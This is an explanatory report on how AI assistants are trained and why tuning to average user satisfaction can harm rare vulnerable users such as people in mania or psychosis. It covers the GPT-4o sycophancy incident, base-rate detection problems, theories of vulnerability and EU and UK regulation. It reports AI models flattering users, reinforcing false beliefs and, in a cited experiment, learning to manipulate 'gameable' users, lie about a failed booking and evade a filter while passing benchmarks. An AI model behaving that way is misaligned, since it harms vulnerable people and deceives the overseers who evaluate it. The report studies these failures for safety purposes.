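# Designing AI assistants for their most vulnerable users

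## One assistant, hundreds of millions of users

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. People use them to write code, draft awkward letters, ask about a rash or work out whether a friend has treated them badly. In any week, a very small share of users are in or near a mental health crisis, and a reply that is harmless to most people can seriously harm someone in that state. Designing an assistant with those few in mind, when it also has to serve everyone else, involves questions about machine learning, psychiatry, the statistics of rare events and how far anyone should protect adults from their own choices.

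### How a company sets an assistant's behaviour

An assistant generates its replies as it goes, and several layers of work shape them. The first is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. It learns grammar, facts and how to continue almost any kind of text. After pretraining alone, it will continue a conspiracy pamphlet about as readily as a medical leaflet. The later layers are meant to narrow the range of what it writes.

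OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company narrows ChatGPT's behavior through training. Trainers first adjust the model on a broad set of model answers written by people or other AI systems. They then use reinforcement learning. The model produces replies to a prompt, reward signals are used to score them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely and the low-scoring kind less likely. Over many rounds, the model develops the habits that the signals reward. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company's staff decide how much weight to give each signal, which OpenAI describes as difficult. In April 2025 the company added a signal based directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise trains Claude on a mix of feedback from people and data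 that its own staff generate from their idea of what Claude's character should be.

Scoring replies requires some notion of a good one, and companies write theirs down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document on how the models in its products should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it contains hard rules, which no user can override, and a larger number of defaults, which users and outside developers can change within limits. The defaults include tone and the norm against flattery. The document is mainly for people to read, and training then pushes the model towards it with incomplete success. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the guidelines 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the gap is probably permanent, because some unusual situations appear only at scale and no training run can cover them all.

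The last layer is the system prompt, instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude.ai includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations. A system prompt is a cruder tool than training, but staff can rewrite it in an evening.

Together these layers produce a behaviour policy, the rule by which an assistant answers any user in any conversation. Training and instructions fix this rule, and it is the same for every user. The replies still vary with what the user asks, and saved preferences or the assistant's memory of earlier chats can lead it to answer the same question differently for two people. A weakness in the policy will affect every user whose conversation exposes it.

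### One change, everyone at once

The clearest demonstration so far began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The release was complete by Friday. The update combined several changes, including the new thumbs-up signal, each of which had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. A small trial with users had gone well, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The updated assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday night, staff rewrote the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the older version, which took about a day.

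In a town with two hundred doctors, some are too agreeable, some are too brusque, and a few are wrong about something important, but their errors differ. A patient whom one doctor indulges may get a blunt answer from another doctor or from a sister, and no memo could make all two hundred doctors more indulgent within a week. An assistant applies the same policy to all its users, so any weakness in how it responds to people who are becoming manic, for example, affects all of them at the same time. Corrections to the policy also reach everyone at once, which would be impossible with two hundred doctors.

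OpenAI called the fault sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It is easiest to detect on questions that have a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which the user stated a wrong answer in the form "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the error 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

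Because personal questions have no agreed correct answers, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared models' responses with humans'. The eleven leading models it tested affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user's own account mentioned manipulation or deception. The option of asking a different company's assistant therefore does less to ease the worry about scale, because the second opinion may be less independent than it looks. In the paper's two experiments on disputes between people, with 1,604 participants in all, sycophantic replies left participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and also raised their trust in the model. Users who like being agreed with will rate such replies highly, and a company that trains on those ratings will make its models more sycophantic.

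### How many people are at risk in a given week

The rest of this report uses three clinical terms. A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence, such as a conviction that passing aircraft are inserting thoughts into one's head. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing what is not there) and disordered thought. Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy. The Australian Psychological Society, quoting the health service Healthdirect, lists grandiose ideas and a reduced need for sleep among its symptoms. Mania and psychosis can occur together. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than they ever have, which makes mania hard for others to recognise and even harder for the person experiencing it.

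OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October with a report of improvements in the model's replies, estimates how often such states show up in ChatGPT. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put weekly users at 800 million, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). The head counts below match those in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which multiplied OpenAI's estimated shares by that figure.

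| What the conversations contain | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows sum to 2.96 million, but some users fall under more than one heading, so the number of people could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as they can, to just under 3 million, if they hardly overlap at all. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are involved over a year. The half a million users who show signs of psychosis or mania each week could be mostly the same people or mostly new ones, and these would be very different problems. Nor do the estimates show what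 part, if any, ChatGPT played in anyone's condition. People had psychotic episodes long before chatbots existed, and any service with 800 million users will include many people who have them. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of the shares. By December 2026 the number of users had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg. If the old shares still held, 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would fall under each of the other two headings. The shares may well not have held, since both the models and the people using them have changed.

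Google's *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes training Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, but doesn't report what share of users are affected. Anthropic has published figures for conversations rather than users. In January 2026, it reported an automated analysis of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, a rating that includes acute crises. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for what the company calls reality distortion, such as when the assistant confirms a delusional belief or makes something up.

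Anthropic's figure of one in 1,300 (0.08%) is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because Anthropic counted conversations rather than users and graded the potential for harm, without being able to confirm that harm followed. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-ups than average, a finding that bears directly on how companies train assistants.

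Estimates depend heavily on the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations for *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. When they required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. When they accepted any mental health content, 4.90% did, or 23 times as many. Neither figure is a count of people in crisis. The OpenAI figures are therefore best read as rough estimates of well under one user in a hundred and well over a hundred thousand people a week.

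### Why rare conditions are hard to detect

An obvious response is to find these users and treat them differently. Whether that can work depends on four quantities that doctors use to judge any medical test.

The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. But a doctor with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition, or who go on to have the event the test is meant to predict.

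In a hypothetical screening program, a million people take a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be superb by most medical standards.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test catches 99 of the 100 ill people. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. So only about 1% of the people flagged (99 of 10,098) are ill, even though the test is as accurate as advertised. To raise the positive predictive value even to 50% at this base rate, its makers would have to increase specificity from 99% to about 99.99%, cutting false alarms a hundredfold.

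OpenAI drew the same comparison, with a disease of the same rarity, to explain why it has to accept false alarms from its system to catch a useful share of the conversations that matter. It estimates the rate for psychosis and mania at 7 in 10,000, which makes the results somewhat better. A detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity, applied to 800 million weekly users, would correctly flag about 554,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so roughly one flag in fifteen would be correct.

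Real detectors fall short of 99%. The one that McBain and colleagues built had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% when they checked it against human judges on 370 randomly chosen conversations. Its positive predictive value was as high as 67% because the topic it detected was fairly common. Their figures imply that around a tenth of the sample had to do with mental health. For a condition that 0.07% of users have, a detector of the same quality would have a positive predictive value of about 1.2%.

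An assistant also usually has less information than a laboratory does. OpenAI concedes that it "rarely knows the user's full situation". Suppose someone writes that they have hardly slept for three nights, have never had so many ideas, and want help with a letter of resignation. The sender may be an engineer who is about to start a company after looking forward to it for years, or someone in the first week of a manic episode who will have lost a career by the end of the month. Most people who send such a message are fine, but the assistant cannot be sure who is asking and needs a single policy for all of them. If it cheerfully drafts the letter for everyone, it helps the person in the manic episode wreck their career. If it asks everyone about their sleep and gives them a helpline number, it patronises many people who are well, and some of them will stop telling it anything.

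## What it means to be a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone for whom an answer harmless to most people carries a raised risk of serious harm, perhaps for one night and perhaps for life. The sender of the resignation letter fits that description if they are manic and doesn't if they are merely excited. But the definition leaves open where the vulnerability comes from. It could lie in who the person is, in what is happening to them this week, or in what the assistant does to them. Philosophers and regulators disagree about this, and their answers pick out different people. Four invented users show how different:

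- A woman has schizophrenia, a long-term illness that can bring episodes of psychosis. Medication has kept her well for six years. She wants a spreadsheet formula that adds up overtime.
- A healthy student of 22 has not slept for four days. He feels superb, and he has begun to see a link between his thesis and the stock market.
- A man lost his wife two months ago. He talks to the assistant every night, mostly about her.
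- A novelist has a narrator who believes the neighbours have bugged his kettle. She wants the next page to be more convincing.

### Labels and layers

Research ethics has traditionally listed vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report, issued by a US national commission in 1979 to protect research participants, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and the institutionalised. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) finds at least three different reasons behind that list. Some people may be unable to give valid consent, some are easier to coerce or exploit, and some face a greater risk of harm. The Belmont Report did not explain how these reasons are related.

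Lists of vulnerable groups are easy to apply, and ethics committees still tend to work from them, according to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*. But the woman with the spreadsheet would always be on almost any list, while the student would be on none. *Shared decision making in mental health* notes that psychiatric patients may have quite different vulnerabilities, or none at all. Committees that labelled these patients vulnerable and kept them out of research for their own protection also left doctors with less evidence about how to treat them. Adding the groups that a list has missed doesn't solve the problem, because the list eventually includes nearly everyone and no longer helps anyone decide whom to look after first.

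The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability in layers. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains that, in her view, a person can gain or lose layers one by one, several can overlap, and each depends on circumstances. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, a study of communities in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, found that some layers lie dormant until an event triggers them, and that one layer can trigger others. The researchers wanted to recruit people whom the pandemic had made more vulnerable, but when they asked local informants who these people were, they often got lists of groups and worried that the lists missed people.

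In Luna's view, the woman's schizophrenia is a dormant layer of vulnerability. It would matter a great deal if she stopped taking her medication, but it has no bearing on an overtime formula. The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to judge each case. An ethics committee can do that for a dozen applications, but a company with more than a billion users would have to automate the judgement and accept the errors that automation brings.

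### Where the vulnerability comes from

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, having needs and depending on other people. Everyone has it, though age, health and support from others affect how much. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. An insured family in a rich country who lose their home to a flood may be vulnerable for some weeks, while a family in a poor country with no help from the state may never recover. Both kinds can be dispositional, meaning the harm could happen, or occurrent, meaning the need is present now. All humans are dispositionally vulnerable to hunger, but most people in rich countries are not at risk of starving today.

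Their remaining category, pathogenic vulnerability, covers cases in which an abusive relationship, an unjust institution or a measure meant to help makes someone more vulnerable. Rogers describes it as a type of situational vulnerability in Edinburgh Law School's *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021). The 2012 paper's main example is the Australian federal government's 2007 intervention in the Northern Territory, which followed an inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children. Rogers and colleagues argue that the policy equated being at risk with being incompetent and made the communities it was supposed to protect vulnerable in new ways.

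An assistant could make a user more vulnerable in two ways. It could be such agreeable company that the bereaved man finds it harder to go back to his friends. A safeguard could also do harm. If the woman mentions her diagnosis in passing and gets a helpline number along with her formula, she will probably not mention it again, and the assistant will have less information to work with if she relapses a year later. Rogers and colleagues want responses to vulnerability to restore people's control over their own lives wherever possible, and to involve them in the process.

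Luna has rejected taxonomies as a practical tool, and *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* warns that relying on a taxonomy alone can turn an ethics review into box-ticking. That criticism seems right for the three headings. The distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability is more useful for an assistant because it explains how the woman can be dispositionally vulnerable and still be fine this afternoon.

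### Vulnerable to whom

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin treats vulnerability as a relation in which a person is vulnerable to a particular party with respect to a particular threat to their interests. The more one party's choices can affect someone's interests, the greater that party's responsibility to protect those interests, whether or not anyone agreed to the arrangement. The standard example is parents' responsibility for their children. The danger of exploitation is greatest when the stronger party has discretion over something the weaker one needs and cannot get elsewhere.

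The bereaved man fits this account best. If the assistant is the only listener he has at two in the morning, he depends on the company that runs it, which can change the assistant's tone or what it remembers about his wife. On Goodin's view, it doesn't matter how he came to depend on the company. The philosopher Eva Kittay disagrees, as do Rogers and colleagues. They argue that how a dependence arose affects both who is responsible for responding to it and what they should do. If they are right, a company whose product encouraged the man's nightly habit owes him something different from a company he turned to in grief on his own. Rogers and colleagues also object that a duty to protect people invites paternalism unless it comes with a duty to respect their autonomy.

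The four accounts give these answers when asked whether each user is vulnerable:

| Account | Woman with the spreadsheet | Student | Bereaved man | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled group | Always | Never | Only if the list includes the bereaved | Never |
| Layers | If something activates the dormant layer | Until he has recovered his sleep | While grief and isolation last | No sign of it |
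| Inherent, situational, pathogenic | Dispositionally, but not now | Now, because of his situation | Now, and more so if the assistant isolates him | Only as everyone is |
| Dependence on a particular party | Hardly, for a formula | While the replies can sway what he does | More so as he relies on it more | Hardly |

The accounts come closest to agreement on the novelist, who does not seem vulnerable even though her text would look the most like psychosis to a program that scans for it. She could become vulnerable if she stopped sleeping and began to wonder whether her narrator was right about the kettle.

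Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2021) argue that digital commerce makes every consumer vulnerable, because companies hold the data, control the relationship and design the environment in which people choose. They would therefore reject sorting users by vulnerability at all. Their argument has some merit here, since all four users face the same behaviour policy and none of them can inspect it. But calling everyone vulnerable doesn't explain why the student needs something tonight that the novelist doesn't.

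### How regulators draw the line

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), better known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, normally requires sales practices to be judged by their effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts use their own judgement, not statistics, to decide how this hypothetical person would react. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of people who are particularly susceptible because of their age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the court instead takes the perspective of an average member of that group.

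The directive covers purchasing decisions. It could apply to an assistant that pressed the bereaved man to upgrade his subscription, but it hardly applies to one that calls the student's theory brilliant. Its foreseeability test, though, works well for AI assistants in general. From its own weekly estimates, OpenAI can foresee that some users will be psychotic or manic, even if it cannot tell which ones.

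Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and insurers, uses a much wider definition. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances make them especially prone to harm, particularly when a firm is careless. It names four drivers: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to shocks, and low capability, such as weak literacy or digital skills. In February 2020, 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, and by October, during the pandemic, 53% did.

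The FCA describes a spectrum of risk rather than concluding that half the country is vulnerable. People move along this spectrum, and some are at higher risk only for the length of a hospital stay. The FCA advises firms not to describe customers as vulnerable when talking to them. It also warns that firms can make matters worse. For example, a lender that offers no relief to a borrower who has lost their job may drive them to more expensive credit. By the FCA's standard, the bereaved man and the woman both have a recognised characteristic, though she may need no different treatment, and the student could qualify through his health or low resilience. This definition is too broad to identify the few users in danger, but the FCA uses it mainly to make firms design products and train staff with vulnerable customers in mind, which is arguably the better use.

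Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

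The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* read disability as long-term impairment. The woman with schizophrenia would therefore belong to a protected group, though helping her with a spreadsheet would not exploit her. The student and the bereaved man need care most tonight, but the student would fall outside the provision for vulnerable people because four sleepless nights are not a long-term impairment. The bereaved man most likely would too, because the guidelines expressly exclude loneliness on the grounds that anyone may experience it. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques might still cover someone who exploited his loneliness.

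### Diagnosis, distress, gullibility and youth

Diagnosis and distress are both poor guides to vulnerability, though they are easily confused with it. The woman has a diagnosis and is well. The student has no diagnosis, and some of the people whose delusions a chatbot reportedly reinforced had no psychiatric history. The student has also rarely felt happier, but is in more immediate danger than the bereaved man, who may cry every night and still be grieving in an ordinary way.

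The student may be the most sceptical person in his department and still be vulnerable, although the directive's word "credulity" suggests that vulnerable people are easily fooled. Four days without sleep can distort anyone's perception and judgement, and he is now less able than usual to check his ideas. Being prone to ordinary errors of reasoning does not make someone unusual in law, either. The European Commission cites a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Compass Banca*, which accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions.

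The case for protection that is always in place is stronger for children. The European Commission points out that children have more trouble judging what is real and become attached to AI systems more easily. But age is a poor guide to what a person needs on a given day, and most adults in crisis are not young. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health*, which deals with old age, objects to inferring that someone is vulnerable from a statistical correlation, and the same caution applies to a sensible fifteen-year-old.

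### What an assistant would need to know

If vulnerability is a lasting trait, identifying it requires information about the person, such as their age or medical history. The assistant would have to ask for this or infer it from old conversations, and data protection law restricts what companies may do with health information. The information would make detection more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of users with a known diagnosis were in an episode in any given week. When a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity flagged someone in that group, it would be right about five times in six, compared with about one time in fifteen across all ChatGPT users. But a detector used only on that group would never examine the student, who has no known diagnosis.

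If vulnerability is a passing state, the conversation may show it. The student might mention the missed nights, or move within an hour from a question about his thesis to a discovery he must announce before morning. An assistant can suggest that he sleep before emailing the whole faculty without seeing his medical record, and the suggestion would do little harm to a well-rested student. The novelist's conversation contains different clues, since she talks about her narrator in the third person and wants the second paragraph shorter.

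When the danger comes from the conversation itself, half of the evidence is the assistant's own writing. A company can check whether the replies have become more admiring with every turn without assessing the user's health. The bereaved man is harder to classify. Each of his evening conversations looks harmless on its own, and it might take sixty of them to show that he has stopped mentioning other people. An assistant could notice that only by keeping a record of him.

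## Why behaviour tuned to typical users fails the rare one

A company can make its assistant worse for the sleepless student while every number it tracks improves, and nobody there has to be careless for this to happen. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies train assistants, and choose between versions of them, largely by how well they satisfy users on average.
2. Vulnerable users are too few to move that average.
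3. Some behaviour that pleases most people seriously harms these few.
4. A harmful change can therefore pass every test. If the people it harms also like it, training will even favour it.

When OpenAI tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users, it looks at aggregate data on ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a commercial social chatbot, whose developers judged most new versions by whether they increased the breadth and depth of users' engagement. One release raised depth by 18.2%. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a way to screen candidate changes with a model trained to predict engagement, including whether a user returns within six hours. The paper acknowledges that this measure cannot distinguish users who return because the assistant was useful from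 those who return because it wasn't. It adds that the screening could discard a change that helps a small group without any reported figure showing the loss, so averages can hide benefits as well as harms.

Companies consider more than user satisfaction. OpenAI also rewards correct and safe answers, and it tests replies about suicide before a launch. The argument still holds if satisfaction decides between versions that have passed those tests.

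### The arithmetic

Suppose 0.07% of users are vulnerable, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The company makes its assistant a little warmer. Each typical user gains 0.1 units of benefit and each vulnerable user loses 100. The average changes by

0.9993 × 0.1 − 0.0007 × 100 = 0.0999 − 0.07 ≈ +0.03

and the company releases the change. The loss to each vulnerable user would have to pass 143 units, more than 1,400 times what a typical user gains, before the average fell.

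That calculation is generous to the company because it assumes someone has measured the harm. The student would probably be delighted to hear that his thesis has cracked the stock market, so a trial based on ratings would enter his 100 units of harm into the average as a small gain.

The company could count serious harms instead. Suppose a trial gives the old version to a million users and the new version to another million. About 700 people in each group are vulnerable. If the new version raises the rate of serious harm among them from 5% to 7%, the trial will record about 35 serious harms with the old version and 49 with the new one. Two equally harmful versions would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so most statisticians would not treat it as evidence of a difference. Released to 800 million people, the new version would seriously harm about 11,200 more of them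 than the old one.

Even this assumes that the analysts know which 700 people to look at. If they don't, and similar events happen to one in 10,000 of the other users for unrelated reasons, the totals become roughly 135 and 149. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten.

A bigger trial would solve part of the problem. With about 3.2 million users per arm, and a way to identify the vulnerable ones, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance threshold. A firm with a billion users can find six million for a trial, but it will have more trouble finding out what happened to them, because job losses and hospital admissions happen outside the app, often weeks later.

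### When the harm earns good ratings

Typical users' ratings outnumber those of vulnerable users. Worse, some evidence suggests that vulnerable users' own ratings may push training towards the replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Anthropic's figures on vulnerable users, separated conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief from those in which users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values. Users rated the false-belief conversations better than average. They rated the others much worse, often because they already regretted what they had done. Ratings seem to reflect a harm only once the user has noticed it, which someone with a growing delusion has not. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated franker replies.

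Companies rarely train on raw ratings alone. They usually train a preference model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit problematic replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies distorted users' beliefs, values or actions about as often as the full set did. That is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but training on a reward that neither favours nor penalises a harm will not remove it.

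Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward makes the problem grow. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each reply to a given prompt by the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a user's false belief half the time, and the reward for agreeing is one point higher than the reward for correcting. At β = 1 the trained model agrees 73% of the time, and at β = 3 it agrees 95% of the time. In general, agreement increases if and only if the agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than the correcting ones. A few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough, even when corrections score better on average. A model that almost never agrees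 with the error to begin with leaves training little to amplify.

The rule applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt contains clues about its writer. In principle, training can therefore raise the reward on the student's messages without changing the model's replies to anyone else, so being rare would not protect him. But real models use most of the same internal machinery for every prompt, and only an experiment can show whether they can learn something so selective.

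### A model that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran that experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In their main setting, the model played a therapist, and simulated users brought it problems such as gambling, drinking and theft. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the top-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the bottom-rated sixteenth, then collected new ones.

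Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating from them. They wanted permission to give in to a temptation. Each user came with notes, imitating an assistant's memory, that described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' worst ideas while still giving everyone else sensible advice. In one published exchange from the therapy setting, the trained model praises a pharmacist with a lottery habit for her plan to sell medicine from work to pay for tickets.

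The model could target gameable users even without the word "gullible" to identify them. The researchers ran versions in which half the users were gameable and the word was replaced by other clues, or by none. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, the model learned to target the red-lovers even faster. When the opening messages were identical, it had to infer from the rest of the conversation which users were gameable. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

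The team tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to three-quarters of the training data. The therapist's harmful behaviour barely declined, but its scores on safety benchmarks improved, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering.** They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. But in a separate setting, where the assistant had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through, the filter stopped the lie and the assistant learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

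The filter backfired because it removed the blatant cases but left borderline ones that still received high ratings, so the model kept learning from those. Ordinary testing would also have missed the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which contain no gameable users and so cannot trigger behaviour that the model shows only to them.

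No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers admit that parts of the set-up are artificial. They showed that ordinary training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but they did not measure how often it does so in commercial assistants.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the work to eleven models of up to 14 billion parameters, using a different training method and making half the users gameable. Selective harm appeared again, though not everywhere. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). In two settings where the model was a general chatbot, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 and +0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to two features of the settings. The therapist's role seems to have made capable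 models careful, but where the model had to infer a user's weakness from a validation-seeking style of writing, capable models were better at detecting and exploiting it. A general-purpose assistant is closer to the chatbot settings. The study did not repeat the 2% condition, and its largest model is far smaller than today's leading ones, so the most striking result of 2024 still lacks a direct replication at scale.

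### What OpenAI's tests missed

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a company came to trust its ratings too much. OpenAI withdrew the update and said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it said the update's changes, including the new thumbs-up signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made the flattery worse.

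OpenAI's checks all missed sycophancy. The standard behaviour tests gave good results, but OpenAI ran no test for sycophancy before release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The trial's metrics showed that people liked the new version, but not why. Some expert testers worried about the new tone and style, but none mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

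The company then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when trial results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, add an early testing phase for volunteers, and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change should help with advice that people come to regret. It may do less for delusions, because among the users Sharma and colleagues found acting on false beliefs, most still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

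The incident is in one respect a poor example of hidden harm, because the update flattered everybody and OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback, within two days of full release, that something was wrong. If the update had flattered only people in the first week of a manic episode, usage and feedback would hardly have changed.

### The same advice, scored for different people

Pre-release tests have their own averaging problem, because whoever grades a reply has some user in mind. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Safe for Whom?* (2025). They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anybody might ask, without personal details. People with professional experience in those fields then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt,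 isolation and chronic illness. A judge scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

The same replies scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. The pattern held for all three assistants and both subjects.

To test whether users could get safer answers by sharing more about themselves, the researchers added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new replies. With more detail, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the generic score. Users would mostly choose the right details to share. When 100 regular users of language models ranked what they would disclose on each health topic, their top five shared an average of 4.5 items with the professionals' top five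 (3.75 for finance). Five details may be too few, or the assistants may have made too little use of them.

The study used a language model, OpenAI's o3, as its judge, and nobody checked the scores against those of human experts. A model that has just read that someone is poor, ill and alone might mark down almost any reply. Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than its size, which seems right. The study also used single questions and clients whose troubles were mostly lasting, so the result does not carry over directly to a student who becomes manic over a long conversation.

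### Aiming at something other than the average

If the average is the wrong target, developers could use a different rule. In the table, U is the change in a user's benefit compared with the old version, and the last column applies each rule to the warmer assistant from the example above.

| Rule | What the company maximises | Result for the warmer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[U], the mean over all users | +0.03, so release it |
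| Worst-off group | min over groups g of E[U in g] | −100, so reject it |
| Mean of the worst outcomes | (1/α) ∫₀^α q(s) ds, where q(s) is the value of U at quantile s | −6.9 at α = 1%, so reject it |

The last rule, known in finance as conditional value at risk, averages the outcomes of the worst-off share α of users. At α = 1%, that share includes all the vulnerable users, who lose 100 each, and a larger number of typical users, who gain 0.1 each. The rule rejects the change for any α below about 70%.

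Both alternatives are harder to use than the table suggests. To protect the worst-off group, a company has to define the groups and know who belongs to them, and the examples of the woman with the spreadsheet and the student show that a list of diagnoses would do this badly. Averaging the worst outcomes avoids the need for groups but requires a true measure of each person's outcome. If the company uses ratings, the worst 1% will be programmers whose code didn't run, and the student will be near the top. The worst-off-group rule is also extreme, because a company following it would have to reject a change that gave every typical user a full unit if it took a tenth of a unit from each vulnerable user.

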